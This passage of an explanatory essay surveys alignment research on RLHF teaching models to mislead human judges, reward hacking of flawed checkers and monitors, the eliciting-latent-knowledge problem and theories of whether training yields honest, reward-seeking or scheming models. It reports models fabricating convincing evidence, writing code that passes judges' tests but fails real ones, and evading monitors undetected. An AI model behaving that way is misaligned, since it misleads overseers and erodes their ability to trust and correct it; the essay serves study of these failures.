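Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges had not become lazier. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier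 model's program.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. The training code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. As a result, the reward model could not score answers for correctness and the policy could not learn to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

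Chandna and his co-authors reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that limited information was part of the design because human judges face it too, but the 2024 paper does not mention this.

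The original results are therefore most informative about training in which honest work cannot earn more reward. A model that has no way to find the right answer can still improve its arguments. The rerun shows that the same kind of reward can improve accuracy when the policy and the reward model both have the relevant facts. However, it covered only one of the three settings and used no human judges. More than a quarter of the final answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were. Chandna and his co-authors accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

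*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extended this research from wrong answers to misleading language. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test set about a marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). A judge who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss paltering.

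### What better evaluation adds

The natural remedy is for developers to judge better, and Wen and colleagues' results support it. When they trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Methods of improving evaluation differ in what they show the judge.

More time helps a judge when the record contains evidence the judge has not examined. Few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in three minutes, and the correct answers came from readers who had no time limit. More time doesn't help the judge of the CUDA installation, because the suppressed error message isn't in the log.

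AI assistance can help people find evidence or just give them another opinion. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. One assistant offered three possible answers with reasons. A second broke the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The majority verdict of three people was right 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% with the first assistant and 64.5% with the second.

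Although these averages are similar, people did better where the AI was right and worse where it needed correcting, which matters for oversight. On questions that the AI model got wrong by itself, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first assistant and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9% with the two assistants. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the differences. Results also varied by task, and accuracy on one set of questions about bias rose by more than 30 percentage points with both assistants.

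Assistance did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which the person sued for a debt never responds. Reviewers checked whether each case met the legal requirements, with an assistant that cited the documents. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their reviewing time fell by over 25%. Citations let reviewers look at the evidence directly. Similarly, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that a fact-checking assistant's search results and verified quotations may be useful even where its reasoning is wrong. This advantage depends on the system under review being unable to alter the documents. An assistant that reads only the quiet CUDA log has no more evidence than the judge, and one that has learned to predict what people will believe (a human simulator) could make the log look more reassuring.

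Ratings given in hindsight can reflect consequences that were not visible at the time. A user who rates the installation a week later may have run into whatever it broke. Waiting is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of a model's answers before people rate them. But a simulation can reveal only the harms that the simulator predicts, and a real delay misses harms that take longer to appear, which was Christiano's worry about judgements made after a year.

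Developers could also leave the judge's view as it is and correct for its limits. If they knew exactly what the judge would believe on seeing each log, they could try to work back from the judge's choices to the true return. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulated cases and obtained the best policy in three. It failed in the example with the table above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers cannot infer from the judge's choices how much worse the judge considers a success with errors suppressed. A reward function that greatly overvalues such a success fits all the feedback as well as the true one. Real judges' beliefs are also hard to write down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reduces this task by modelling beliefs about the features of an outcome, which avoids storing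 a complete table of beliefs.

### Why a small blind spot can matter more than a large random error

Judges who are right 99% of the time are not necessarily safer than judges who are right 60% of the time, because safety depends on whether a policy can cause the judges' errors.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability ρ⁺ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability ρ⁻, at random. A good answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a bad one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

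1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Good answers still earn more on average as long as the judge's two error rates add up to less than 100%. If both are 40%, good answers earn 0.6 and bad ones 0.4. The training signal is weak but correct, and the policy can't make errors in its favour more likely.

Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but accepts every answer that contains a certain word. If the word appears in 1% of answers before training, the judge wrongly accepts at most 1% of answers. But any answer with the word gets a reward of 1, while an honest attempt by a model that is right 20% of the time gets 0.2 on average. Training can therefore make the word more common until it appears in every answer, and the error rate measured before training no longer applies.

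Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, with a program as the judge. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the program accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like computer code and then make up the result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct judge, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026). By contrast, in another study in the survey, a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of its questions scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards.

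Shrinking a blind spot can make a model perform worse. Egashira and colleagues had the program accept answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the model stopped improving early. When they halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side, the model did even worse, probably because the reward now pushed its answers in one direction.

Some blind spots do less damage. In the same experiments, a phrase that was rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers usually became rarer. Random errors can also do harm, and one model in Gupta and Joshi's survey collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed. Planted errors may be easier to exploit than those in existing tests, so *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the false acceptances of a test suite already in use. Gupta and Joshi list one such case, in which faulty tests raised the training reward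 by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems.

Human judges have predictable blind spots. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' pilot study habitually wrote a few simple tests, which a program can pass while failing on harder inputs. In the CUDA example, the agent can produce a log with no error messages whenever an installation fails. Occasionally checking the true outcome may help. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct judge on one training step in ten, accuracy mostly recovered in the milder cases, but the "python" case needed a correct judge on every second step. In most cases, the model kept the rewarded habit but also learned to solve the problems.

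## Honest answers versus predictions of what people will believe

A judge who can't tell from a log whether an installation failed could ask the agent. If agents reliably reported what they knew, gaps in the judge's view would matter much less. But developers have to train a model to answer questions, and they can mark its answers only by what they themselves believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that affect its outputs without appearing in them.

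### The vault, the camera and the reporter

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, much like the vault in Roger and colleagues' later test programs. People can watch the room through a camera, but the vault's machinery is too complicated for them to operate. A neural network called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

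The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a theft. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond. In this sense, it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output on the same network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

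The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only questions that people can answer confidently. Developers let a weaker AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude and easy to see, and people label what happened. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

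### Why the direct translator and the human simulator agree in training

To look for failures, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each value of a variable given the variables that point to it. Once some values are known, the network can be used to infer the rest. The paper assumes that the people who label the videos also reason with such a network, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

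A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It can search the points in space for the diamond and report where it is. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers with that conclusion.

| What happens | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
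|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps a robber out | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber covers the lens in plain view and takes the diamond | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| A robber plays a flawless recording to the camera and takes the diamond | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

Training cases look like the first two rows. Let w(x) be the true answer in case x, and let h(x) be the answer a person gives after watching the video, which is used as the training label. The human simulator outputs h(x), so it matches every label. The direct translator outputs w(x), provided the predictor has modelled the case correctly, so its error rate in training is the share of cases where h(x) and w(x) differ.

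If developers include only cases where people are right, the translator and the simulator both have an error rate of zero, measured against the labels. If people mislabel 0.3% of the cases, the translator's error rate is 0.3% and the simulator's is still zero. Careful labelling can therefore at best make the two error rates equal, unless the labels contain information that the simulated person lacks.

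A reporter that acts as a human simulator would also be useless as a safeguard. A plan that fools people would pass any check based on the reporter's answers, and the search could find such a plan.

### Better-informed judges

The labels can carry more information if a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it.

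Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. The reporter's answers match the operator's labels because the operator and the observer share a basic understanding of the world. The reporter fails later, when the AI exploits something no human understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt computer memory.

AI assistants could extend that understanding by running experiments, proposing hypotheses and explaining what they find. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that developers can make such assistants honest. Even so, extending human understanding may take more computation than training a predictor, because training adjusts a network in whatever way improves its predictions, whereas people have to understand each addition to their science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an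 AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. With a similar amount of computation, the predictor could then contain knowledge that the assisted judges lack, and a reporter that simulates those judges would fit all their labels.

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, searches directly for the change to human beliefs that would most improve people's predictions, without doing the science first. But the best set of beliefs for predicting video might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the footage very well without knowing how to label the diamond's location. Researchers call this an ontology mismatch, because the two sets of beliefs divide the world into different things.

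Better judges still help despite these counterexamples, because each improvement enlarges the set of situations in which a simulator has to give the right answer. But the set may still not include every situation a more capable AI can create.

### Penalties for complexity and computation

When two reporters' answers match the labels equally well, a change to the training method might determine which reporter is learned. Developers can add a penalty to the training score so that training favours the reporter with the smaller penalty.

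One natural approach is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, even to answer a single question. A translator needs only the rules that link human concepts to the predictor's variables, and fewer of them if it answers only one kind of question.

However, the size of the human model is fixed, while the translator's rules may grow with the predictor. Suppose a predictor represents the world in terms of fundamental physics. To report how many people are in a room, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and eventually to people. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated this could become, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

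Penalising computation time is more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human model for each question, whereas the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The translator's advantage might grow as the predictor improves, because a simulator that tries to draw every conclusion a person could draw needs more and more computation.

The counterexample depends on the training questions being easy enough for the simulator to answer with a modest, fixed amount of reasoning, while the translator may have to search a network of 10¹³ variables. Harder questions don't automatically help, since both reporters could fail on a question about an encrypted message. Developers would need questions that the translator can answer with little computation but the simulator cannot. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and considered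 this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator, which answers as a person watching the predicted video would, needs that video, and the predictor produces it last. The translator, which reports what the predictor knows, can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait for the video, in case it shows, for example, a fake screen in front of the camera ripping later.

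But what people will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, and only then decide whether to steal the diamond. A reporter that only predicts what people will believe can stop after the tampering and answer "yes, the diamond is there". The honest reporter has to keep following the robber to find out whether the diamond is stolen, so the penalty favours the dishonest one.

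In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One proposal considers a series of robberies in which a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera, first in one second, then in half a second, and so on until the camera cannot catch the movement. A translator gives much the same answer throughout, but a simulator reports the theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, then says that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise such sudden changes in answer between nearly identical situations.

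It is hard to define "nearly identical" for the predictor's internal states. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world that state describes. An honest reporter would then also have to change its answer sharply.

Another group of proposals rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance by letting it guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could convey that information through its wording. If developers prevent this, it might still encode the information in made-up answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that only this more elaborate trick could defeat, because it thought such a counterexample required a substantial extra assumption.

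### Why a worst case is not a forecast

Christiano and colleagues consider a training method defeated if they can describe one possible world in which it fails. They do not expect a real predictor to be a tidy Bayesian network, and they call the physics example "not particularly realistic". They use such cases because a method that works whatever the predictor's internal structure should also work in simple cases.

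A counterexample must still involve a model that understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and has the knowledge to give a better one. For example, a model might report that a diamond is in the room even though it predicts the footage on the basis that a fake has replaced the diamond. A dispute over whether something assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry would not count.

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) explains ARC's general policy of assuming the worst, instead of extrapolating from current systems, when a method's success depends on unknown facts such as how advanced AI systems generalise. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method could work until AI systems reached roughly human ability and break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also noted that researchers can test many methods on paper in the time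 it takes to run one experiment.

A limitation of this approach is that a counterexample doesn't show how likely a method is to fail. A method that produced honest reporters in 99 of 100 plausible worlds would still fail the test. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that people who are optimistic about alignment often expect ordinary training on confident answers to generalise honestly, or expect weaker AI systems to help solve the problem before it becomes serious. The counterexamples don't contradict either expectation. Experiments are needed to find out how often honesty generalises, and Christiano has proposed some. In the report, he estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

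### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a whole class of training methods cannot guarantee honesty, rather than finding a new counterexample for every proposal. They describe training with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. Circles stand for events, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its score. An arrow into an event marks a cause, and an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

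In the main example, an agent answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the readings for temperature, rainfall and wind, which both the agent and the developers see. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score because the developers do not observe sunshine and so cannot base a score directly on it.

Situations outside training appear as changes to the probabilities in the diagram. For example, the reports might come from a hotter country, or a wind gauge might jam and always show no wind. An agent is robustly capable if it responds to every such change with the policy that has the highest expected score. If another weather station supplies the correct answers for scoring, a robustly capable agent that learns of the jam estimates the wind from the other readings instead of the gauge. An agent can also be robustly capable on a limited set of situations, such as those in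 training.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely. A football referee who trusts assistants who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when repeating one of their mistakes. Under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with enough information to determine the answer is truthful exactly when it is honest. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, without knowing what the agent believes.

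This works only as long as the evaluator, the person or program that marks the answers, is right. Let Y be the true answer, E the answer that the evaluator considers correct, and I the information the agent has, including the question. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake when

the most likely value of E given I ≠ the most likely value of Y given I.

Suppose all three readings together imply a 30% chance of sunshine, but the evaluator looks mainly at the temperature and has a 95% chance of saying "sunny". The honest answer, "not sunny", then earns a point only 5% of the time, while "sunny" earns one 95% of the time. Random mistakes, by contrast, weaken the reward for honest answers but reverse it only if they are very frequent.

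The theorem about learnable mistakes follows almost directly. An agent gets the point when its answer matches the evaluator's, so an agent with the highest expected score must give the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's co-authors, implies that such an agent has an accurate model of the world, so when the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, the agent knows that a different answer is more likely to be true. Every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest if the evaluator makes such mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues call this kind of agent an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator it imitates need not be human.

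The proof covers only the training situations in which these mistakes occur. An agent could copy the evaluator's habitual mistakes in training but answer new kinds of questions honestly. In a comparable result, Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic models often kept the rewarded phrase but also learned to solve the problems.

The second theorem, the impossibility result, concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues compare two goals:

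- U gives a point for the answer that is most likely to be true.
- Ũ gives a point for the answer that matches the evaluator's.

In every training situation, the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that pursues Ũ with perfect skill everywhere therefore gets full marks in training, so a training method that may produce any agent with full marks may produce this one. When the agent later meets a situation in which the evaluator would be wrong, it gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one. Developers who use such a method cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

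### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training. By this, Friedl and colleagues mean that, as far as developers can tell, training might produce either agent. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof adds that a fully capable simulator with a perfect training record exists. This is the same ambiguity that lets two policies earn equal scores on any finite training set.

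An honest agent also gets the maximum score, so the same method may produce one instead. The theorem gives no probabilities. It applies equally whether a method produces a simulator half the time or once in a million runs, as long as developers cannot rule out that outcome.

The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as an impossibility for any training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But a method could use only behavioural feedback and still not be indifferent. For example, the theorem would not apply if developers had good reason to believe that their training algorithm always finds the direct translator first.

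Other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is. The agent and the developers use the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world. An impossibility result is stronger when it holds even under such favourable conditions. The theorem about learnable mistakes also has technical conditions. For example, the agent's answers must not affect anything in the environment that influences its score, which fits a weather reporter better than an agent whose reports determine what people do next.

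The theorem about mistakes also requires the agent to get the highest possible score, which matters because real data always contain some errors. Suppose training minimises the share of wrong answers plus a penalty, and the simulator's penalty is 0.002 higher than the translator's. Training then favours the translator as long as people mislabel fewer than 0.2% of the cases in ways the simulator can copy. Christiano and colleagues made the general point in 2021 that if a training method favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect, it will also do so when the data contain few enough errors.

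They suggested several ways to stay below that limit. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, and train a second AI to point out how a label might be wrong. Developers could also relabel or remove the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing cases.

### What the theorem leaves open

Better evaluators are useful, but the theorem still applies unless they are right in every situation that could arise. Adding hard cases with unreliable labels can make matters worse, because it turns possible future mistakes into mistakes that training rewards.

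Feedback based on a model's internals falls outside the class of methods in the abstract, and Friedl and colleagues list it as a direction for future work. In principle, developers could reward a reporter for using the predictor's representation of the diamond, rather than only for describing the diamond correctly. *Two challenges for ELK* points out that, in practice, it is hard to distinguish a network's beliefs from its other representations. A network that predicts people well probably represents both what they believe and what is true, and a method that picks out people's beliefs instead of the truth has found the human simulator again.

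The remaining possibility is a training method whose inductive bias favours honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for a system called the Scientist AI. Most of the system's training data take the form "author A wrote X", which is a true statement about the author even if X is false. The system must treat "X is true" as a separate, unobserved statement and estimate its probability. Users can ask whether the diamond is in the room or use a differently worded question to ask what a person would say about it. A prediction of human belief is the correct answer to the second question, so the model can learn to make such predictions without using them to answer the first.

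Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. The two papers are compatible because Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favour the factual reading of "X is true", since facts usually explain what many different people write more compactly than other explanations do. If many witnesses describe the same diamond, its presence explains all their statements at once. The argument is less convincing for errors that people share, since a single flawless fake recording would also explain why every witness reports a diamond. Bengio and colleagues call such assumptions empirical premises that still need validation, and say that their design only partly solves ELK because a network may have beliefs that it cannot express in words.

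They argue that safety does not require a complete solution. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they expect such predictors to be rare. Their bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is 100 million, the bound rises to 10%.

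The human simulator is a hard case for this argument. Its mistakes are coordinated, but they come from the single rule of answering as people would, and a network trained largely on human statements can use that rule for other purposes too. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because their training doesn't reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers. That removes one reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but a human simulator can arise without such a reward because imitating people is easier to learn than translating.

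## What might decide which policy training finds

An honest policy and one that only looks honest can both fit the same training data. Researchers have suggested that which one training finds could depend on mistakes in the labels, the simplicity of each policy, the order in which the model learns, the way reward acts on it, and the variety of its training tasks. Most of the arguments are theoretical, and several can favour either policy, depending on quantities that are hard to measure.

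### Mistakes in the labels

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued after conversations with Christiano that labelling errors directly favour a model that plays the "training game". Such a model does whatever scores well in training while appearing helpful, so it gains from predictable labelling errors, as the human simulator does.

A calculation in bits suggests that a few labelling mistakes could decide the outcome. A policy's simplicity can be measured by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the policy's probability before any data arrive, so an intended policy that is 100 bits simpler than its rival starts out 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times more probable. Each label then changes the odds according to how probable each policy made that label.

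Suppose the two policies give equal probabilities to all the correct labels. Where people make a systematic error, the intended policy gives their label a probability of 0.01, and the rival, which models the people, gives it 0.99. Each error then costs the intended policy

log₂(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits.

The intended policy is still ahead by less than one bit after 15 errors, and the sixteenth puts the rival ahead. If people mislabel 0.3% of examples in this predictable way, about 5,300 examples contain 16 errors. The intended policy's advantage in simplicity stays at 100 bits however much data developers collect, so at a constant error rate the rival eventually overtakes it.

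The rival gains 6.6 bits each time it correctly predicts an error, but loses 6.6 bits each time it predicts an error and people get the answer right. If it predicts 20 errors and only 12 occur, it gains about 27 bits overall, which is not enough to cancel the intended policy's 100-bit advantage. It gains nothing from random errors, because neither policy can predict them. The intended policy also loses less on each error if it is less confident. If it gives each error a probability of 0.2, the rival must correctly predict 44 errors to cancel the advantage, although the intended policy then loses about 0.3 bits on every correct label in similar cases.

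The outcome of gradient descent may not match this calculation. The calculation compares complete policies, as if all of them were available from the start, but gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a single network in small steps that lower the loss. If the network contains nothing like a model of the people who label its data, their errors can't yet strengthen one, and the steps towards such a model may not lower the loss.

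The errors still push hard on the network. For a yes-or-no label under the usual logarithmic loss, the push on the model's log-odds equals one minus the probability the model assigned to that label. That is 0.99 for an error assigned a probability of 1% and 0.01 for a correct label assigned 99%, so 16 such errors push as hard as nearly 1,600 correct labels. They might push the network to develop a general model of the labellers or just to memorise 16 exceptions, and which it does is an open question. Memorising an exception uses more bits than it saves, since picking out one example from a million takes about 20 bits and saves only 6.6. But training does not usually penalise a large network for its parameters in this way, and large networks memorise easily.

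Optimists can point out that networks cope well with wrong labels. David Rolnick and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network could still recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy after training on 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. More recently, a language model in Gupta and Joshi's survey lost less than four percentage points when 40% of its questions had reversed rewards.

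The reply is that people's mistakes follow patterns a model can learn. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with a flawed reward and a monitor that made systematic errors. When the monitor's verdicts reduced the reward, models learned to hack it in ways the monitor did not detect. Removing the flagged examples from training did not prevent reward hacking either. The models had between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be very capable to exploit a monitor's errors.

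Cloud's result is good evidence that a model learns to exploit patterned errors. It is weaker evidence that the model learns a general policy of predicting the overseer, because a model can learn one trick that a monitor misses without representing the monitor. The bits calculation has the same limitation. If all 16 errors are of one kind, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word, then "use that word" explains them in far fewer bits than a model of human judgement does. A general model of the overseer starts to save bits when the errors are too varied for a short list of tricks to cover.

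### Which rule is simpler

Karnofsky doubted that perfect labels would solve the problem. He saw no particular reason for training to disfavour the training game even then, and he had a vague intuition that its rule, "do what gets treated as intended", was simpler than "do what was intended". The first rule refers to somebody's approval, which is an event that happens during training, while the second refers to something that people often find hard to define even for themselves.

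But a rule that is short in English may be complex to represent inside a network. A coding agent that aims to have its repairs treated as good has to know which files the programmer reads, what the tests cover and what kind of report sounds convincing. It also has to know how to repair software, since honest work is often the easiest way to get approval. An agent that simply repairs faults needs only the knowledge of how to repair software. On this view, the corrupting policy is the intended policy plus a model of the overseer, much as the human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning.

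The comparison changes for a language model, which learns to predict a huge amount of human writing before anyone rewards it. This stage, called pretraining, gives it usable concepts of helpfulness and honesty. Later training only has to connect these concepts, which the model already has, to its behaviour, and that may take little information. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, however much text it took to learn the concept.

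This is probably the best reason to think that the intended policy is easy to find. However, human writing also describes examiners, auditors, flatterers and people who cheat in tests, so a pretrained model already has concepts for the rival policy too. If both policies only have to point to an existing concept, the difference between them may be much smaller than 100 bits. Two errors at 6.6 bits each would cancel a lead of 10 bits. Pretraining could therefore make honesty easier to learn but also let fewer errors cancel its lead.

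The model's starting point may also favour honesty. If a model already answers most questions like a helpful writer, it begins reinforcement learning close to the intended policy, however long the two rules are. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how much the starting point matters. Geodesic calls the alignment-relevant properties a model has acquired before heavy reinforcement learning its "pre-RL alignment checkpoint". The paper's toy model illustrates a rich-get-richer dynamic. A model can be rewarded only for what it tries, so a pattern that is common at the start gets more chances to grow. The dynamic can therefore strengthen flattery as well as honesty, depending on what the model learned in earlier stages.

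Simplicity may separate reward-seekers from schemers more clearly than it separates either from honest models. Redwood Research notes that each has a single goal that applies in every context, which training might favour because it reinforces such a pattern in many situations. A schemer must also work out that high scores serve its long-term goal, and be ready to stop seeking them if that changes. That readiness does nothing during training, so it might disappear and leave an ordinary reward-seeker.

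Karnofsky found this plausible but was less than convinced. For a model that already thinks a lot about its situation, one more thought about why it should behave well may cost very little. Christiano, "without thinking carefully", split his own guess about deceptive alignment into four equal parts of 25%:

- It becomes a major challenge early enough that people today need to deal with it.
- It becomes a challenge too far in the future to be worth thinking about now.
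- It never arises if developers are careful and take simple precautions that they already understand.
- It never happens with modern machine learning, however careless they are.

Karnofsky thought the training game much more likely than deceptive alignment, because ordinary training probably rewards it directly.

### What a model learns first

A model acquires abilities one after another, so training need not select between two finished policies. Ngo argued in his debate with Christiano that the order favours the intended policy. A model can understand instructions before it can predict its overseer. For example, a coding agent understands what "make the login page load" means well before it can tell which of its changes a reviewer will read. If reward first strengthens the concepts the model has at that point, following instructions may become its motive. By the time it can predict its overseer,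 it already scores well, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

This resembles the case in the toy model where an agent learns honest habits while it is still bad at tampering. There is some theoretical support for the general idea that simpler policies come first. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models such as neural networks in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. A policy's regret, G, is the amount by which its reward falls short of the best possible. Its local learning coefficient, λ, is a measure of complexity that depends on how precisely the parameters must be set for the regret to stay low. After n examples, the theory favours, roughly, the policy with the smallest value of

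n·G + λ·log n.

For example, suppose a simple policy has G = 0.05 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has G = 0.01 and λ = 30. After 1,000 examples, the simple policy has the lower value, 119 compared with 217, so the theory favours it. After 10,000 examples, the values are 592 and 376, so the theory favours the complex policy. The switch happens at about 4,200 examples.

The paper tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid in which an agent learns to move around. The agent learned in stages. Its regret fell sharply at certain moments while the estimated complexity rose, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". The agent had no human grader to understand or deceive, so the experiment supports the claim that learning happens in stages but doesn't show at which stage honesty or deception would appear.

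The formula both helps and hurts Ngo's argument, because it favours a simple policy early but a more complex, higher-scoring one once there is enough evidence. Suppose grading errors cause an honest policy to average 0.002 less reward than a rival whose λ is higher by 20. The rival overtakes it after about 117,000 examples. Reducing the errors delays this, but only removing them all prevents it. Gradient descent may not follow this formula to the end, for the same reasons that it may not follow the arithmetic in bits, and a good policy that comes first could last throughout a finite training run.

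One of Christiano's replies to Ngo was that a motive learned early has to survive many later updates that favour a competing one. He argued that a model that follows instructions with no regard for what gets rewarded would probably score significantly worse in training than one that does what the instruction-giver would rate highly. He also thought the second model's rule was, if anything, better specified.

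It is also unclear what an early motive consists of. A weak model that has learned to follow instructions may not yet distinguish what a person wants from what the person will approve of, because the two never differ in its simple tasks. When it later learns to tell them apart, its early motive could lead it to pursue either. Ngo's argument would be much stronger if the model learned the distinction early, in tasks where the overseer could still recognise the right answer and reward it.

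Christiano put some hope in what he called "short hops". A model that behaves well on simple, well-checked tasks might also behave well on tasks slightly harder than its overseers can check, even if its good behaviour doesn't extend to tasks that no person can judge. People could then use that model to help them oversee the next one, and each hop would require much less generalisation than a single long jump.

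Even reliable hops can add up to an unreliable chain. If good behaviour has a 95% chance of surviving each hop, independently of the others, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. At 99% per hop, that rises to about 90%. People might notice a failed hop and go back, which would improve these odds. Or a model that has gone wrong could help to hide the failure from its overseers, and every later hop would then build on it. Christiano's rough odds in that debate, which left both a good and a bad generalisation quite likely, fit this uncertainty.

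### Whether reward becomes the goal

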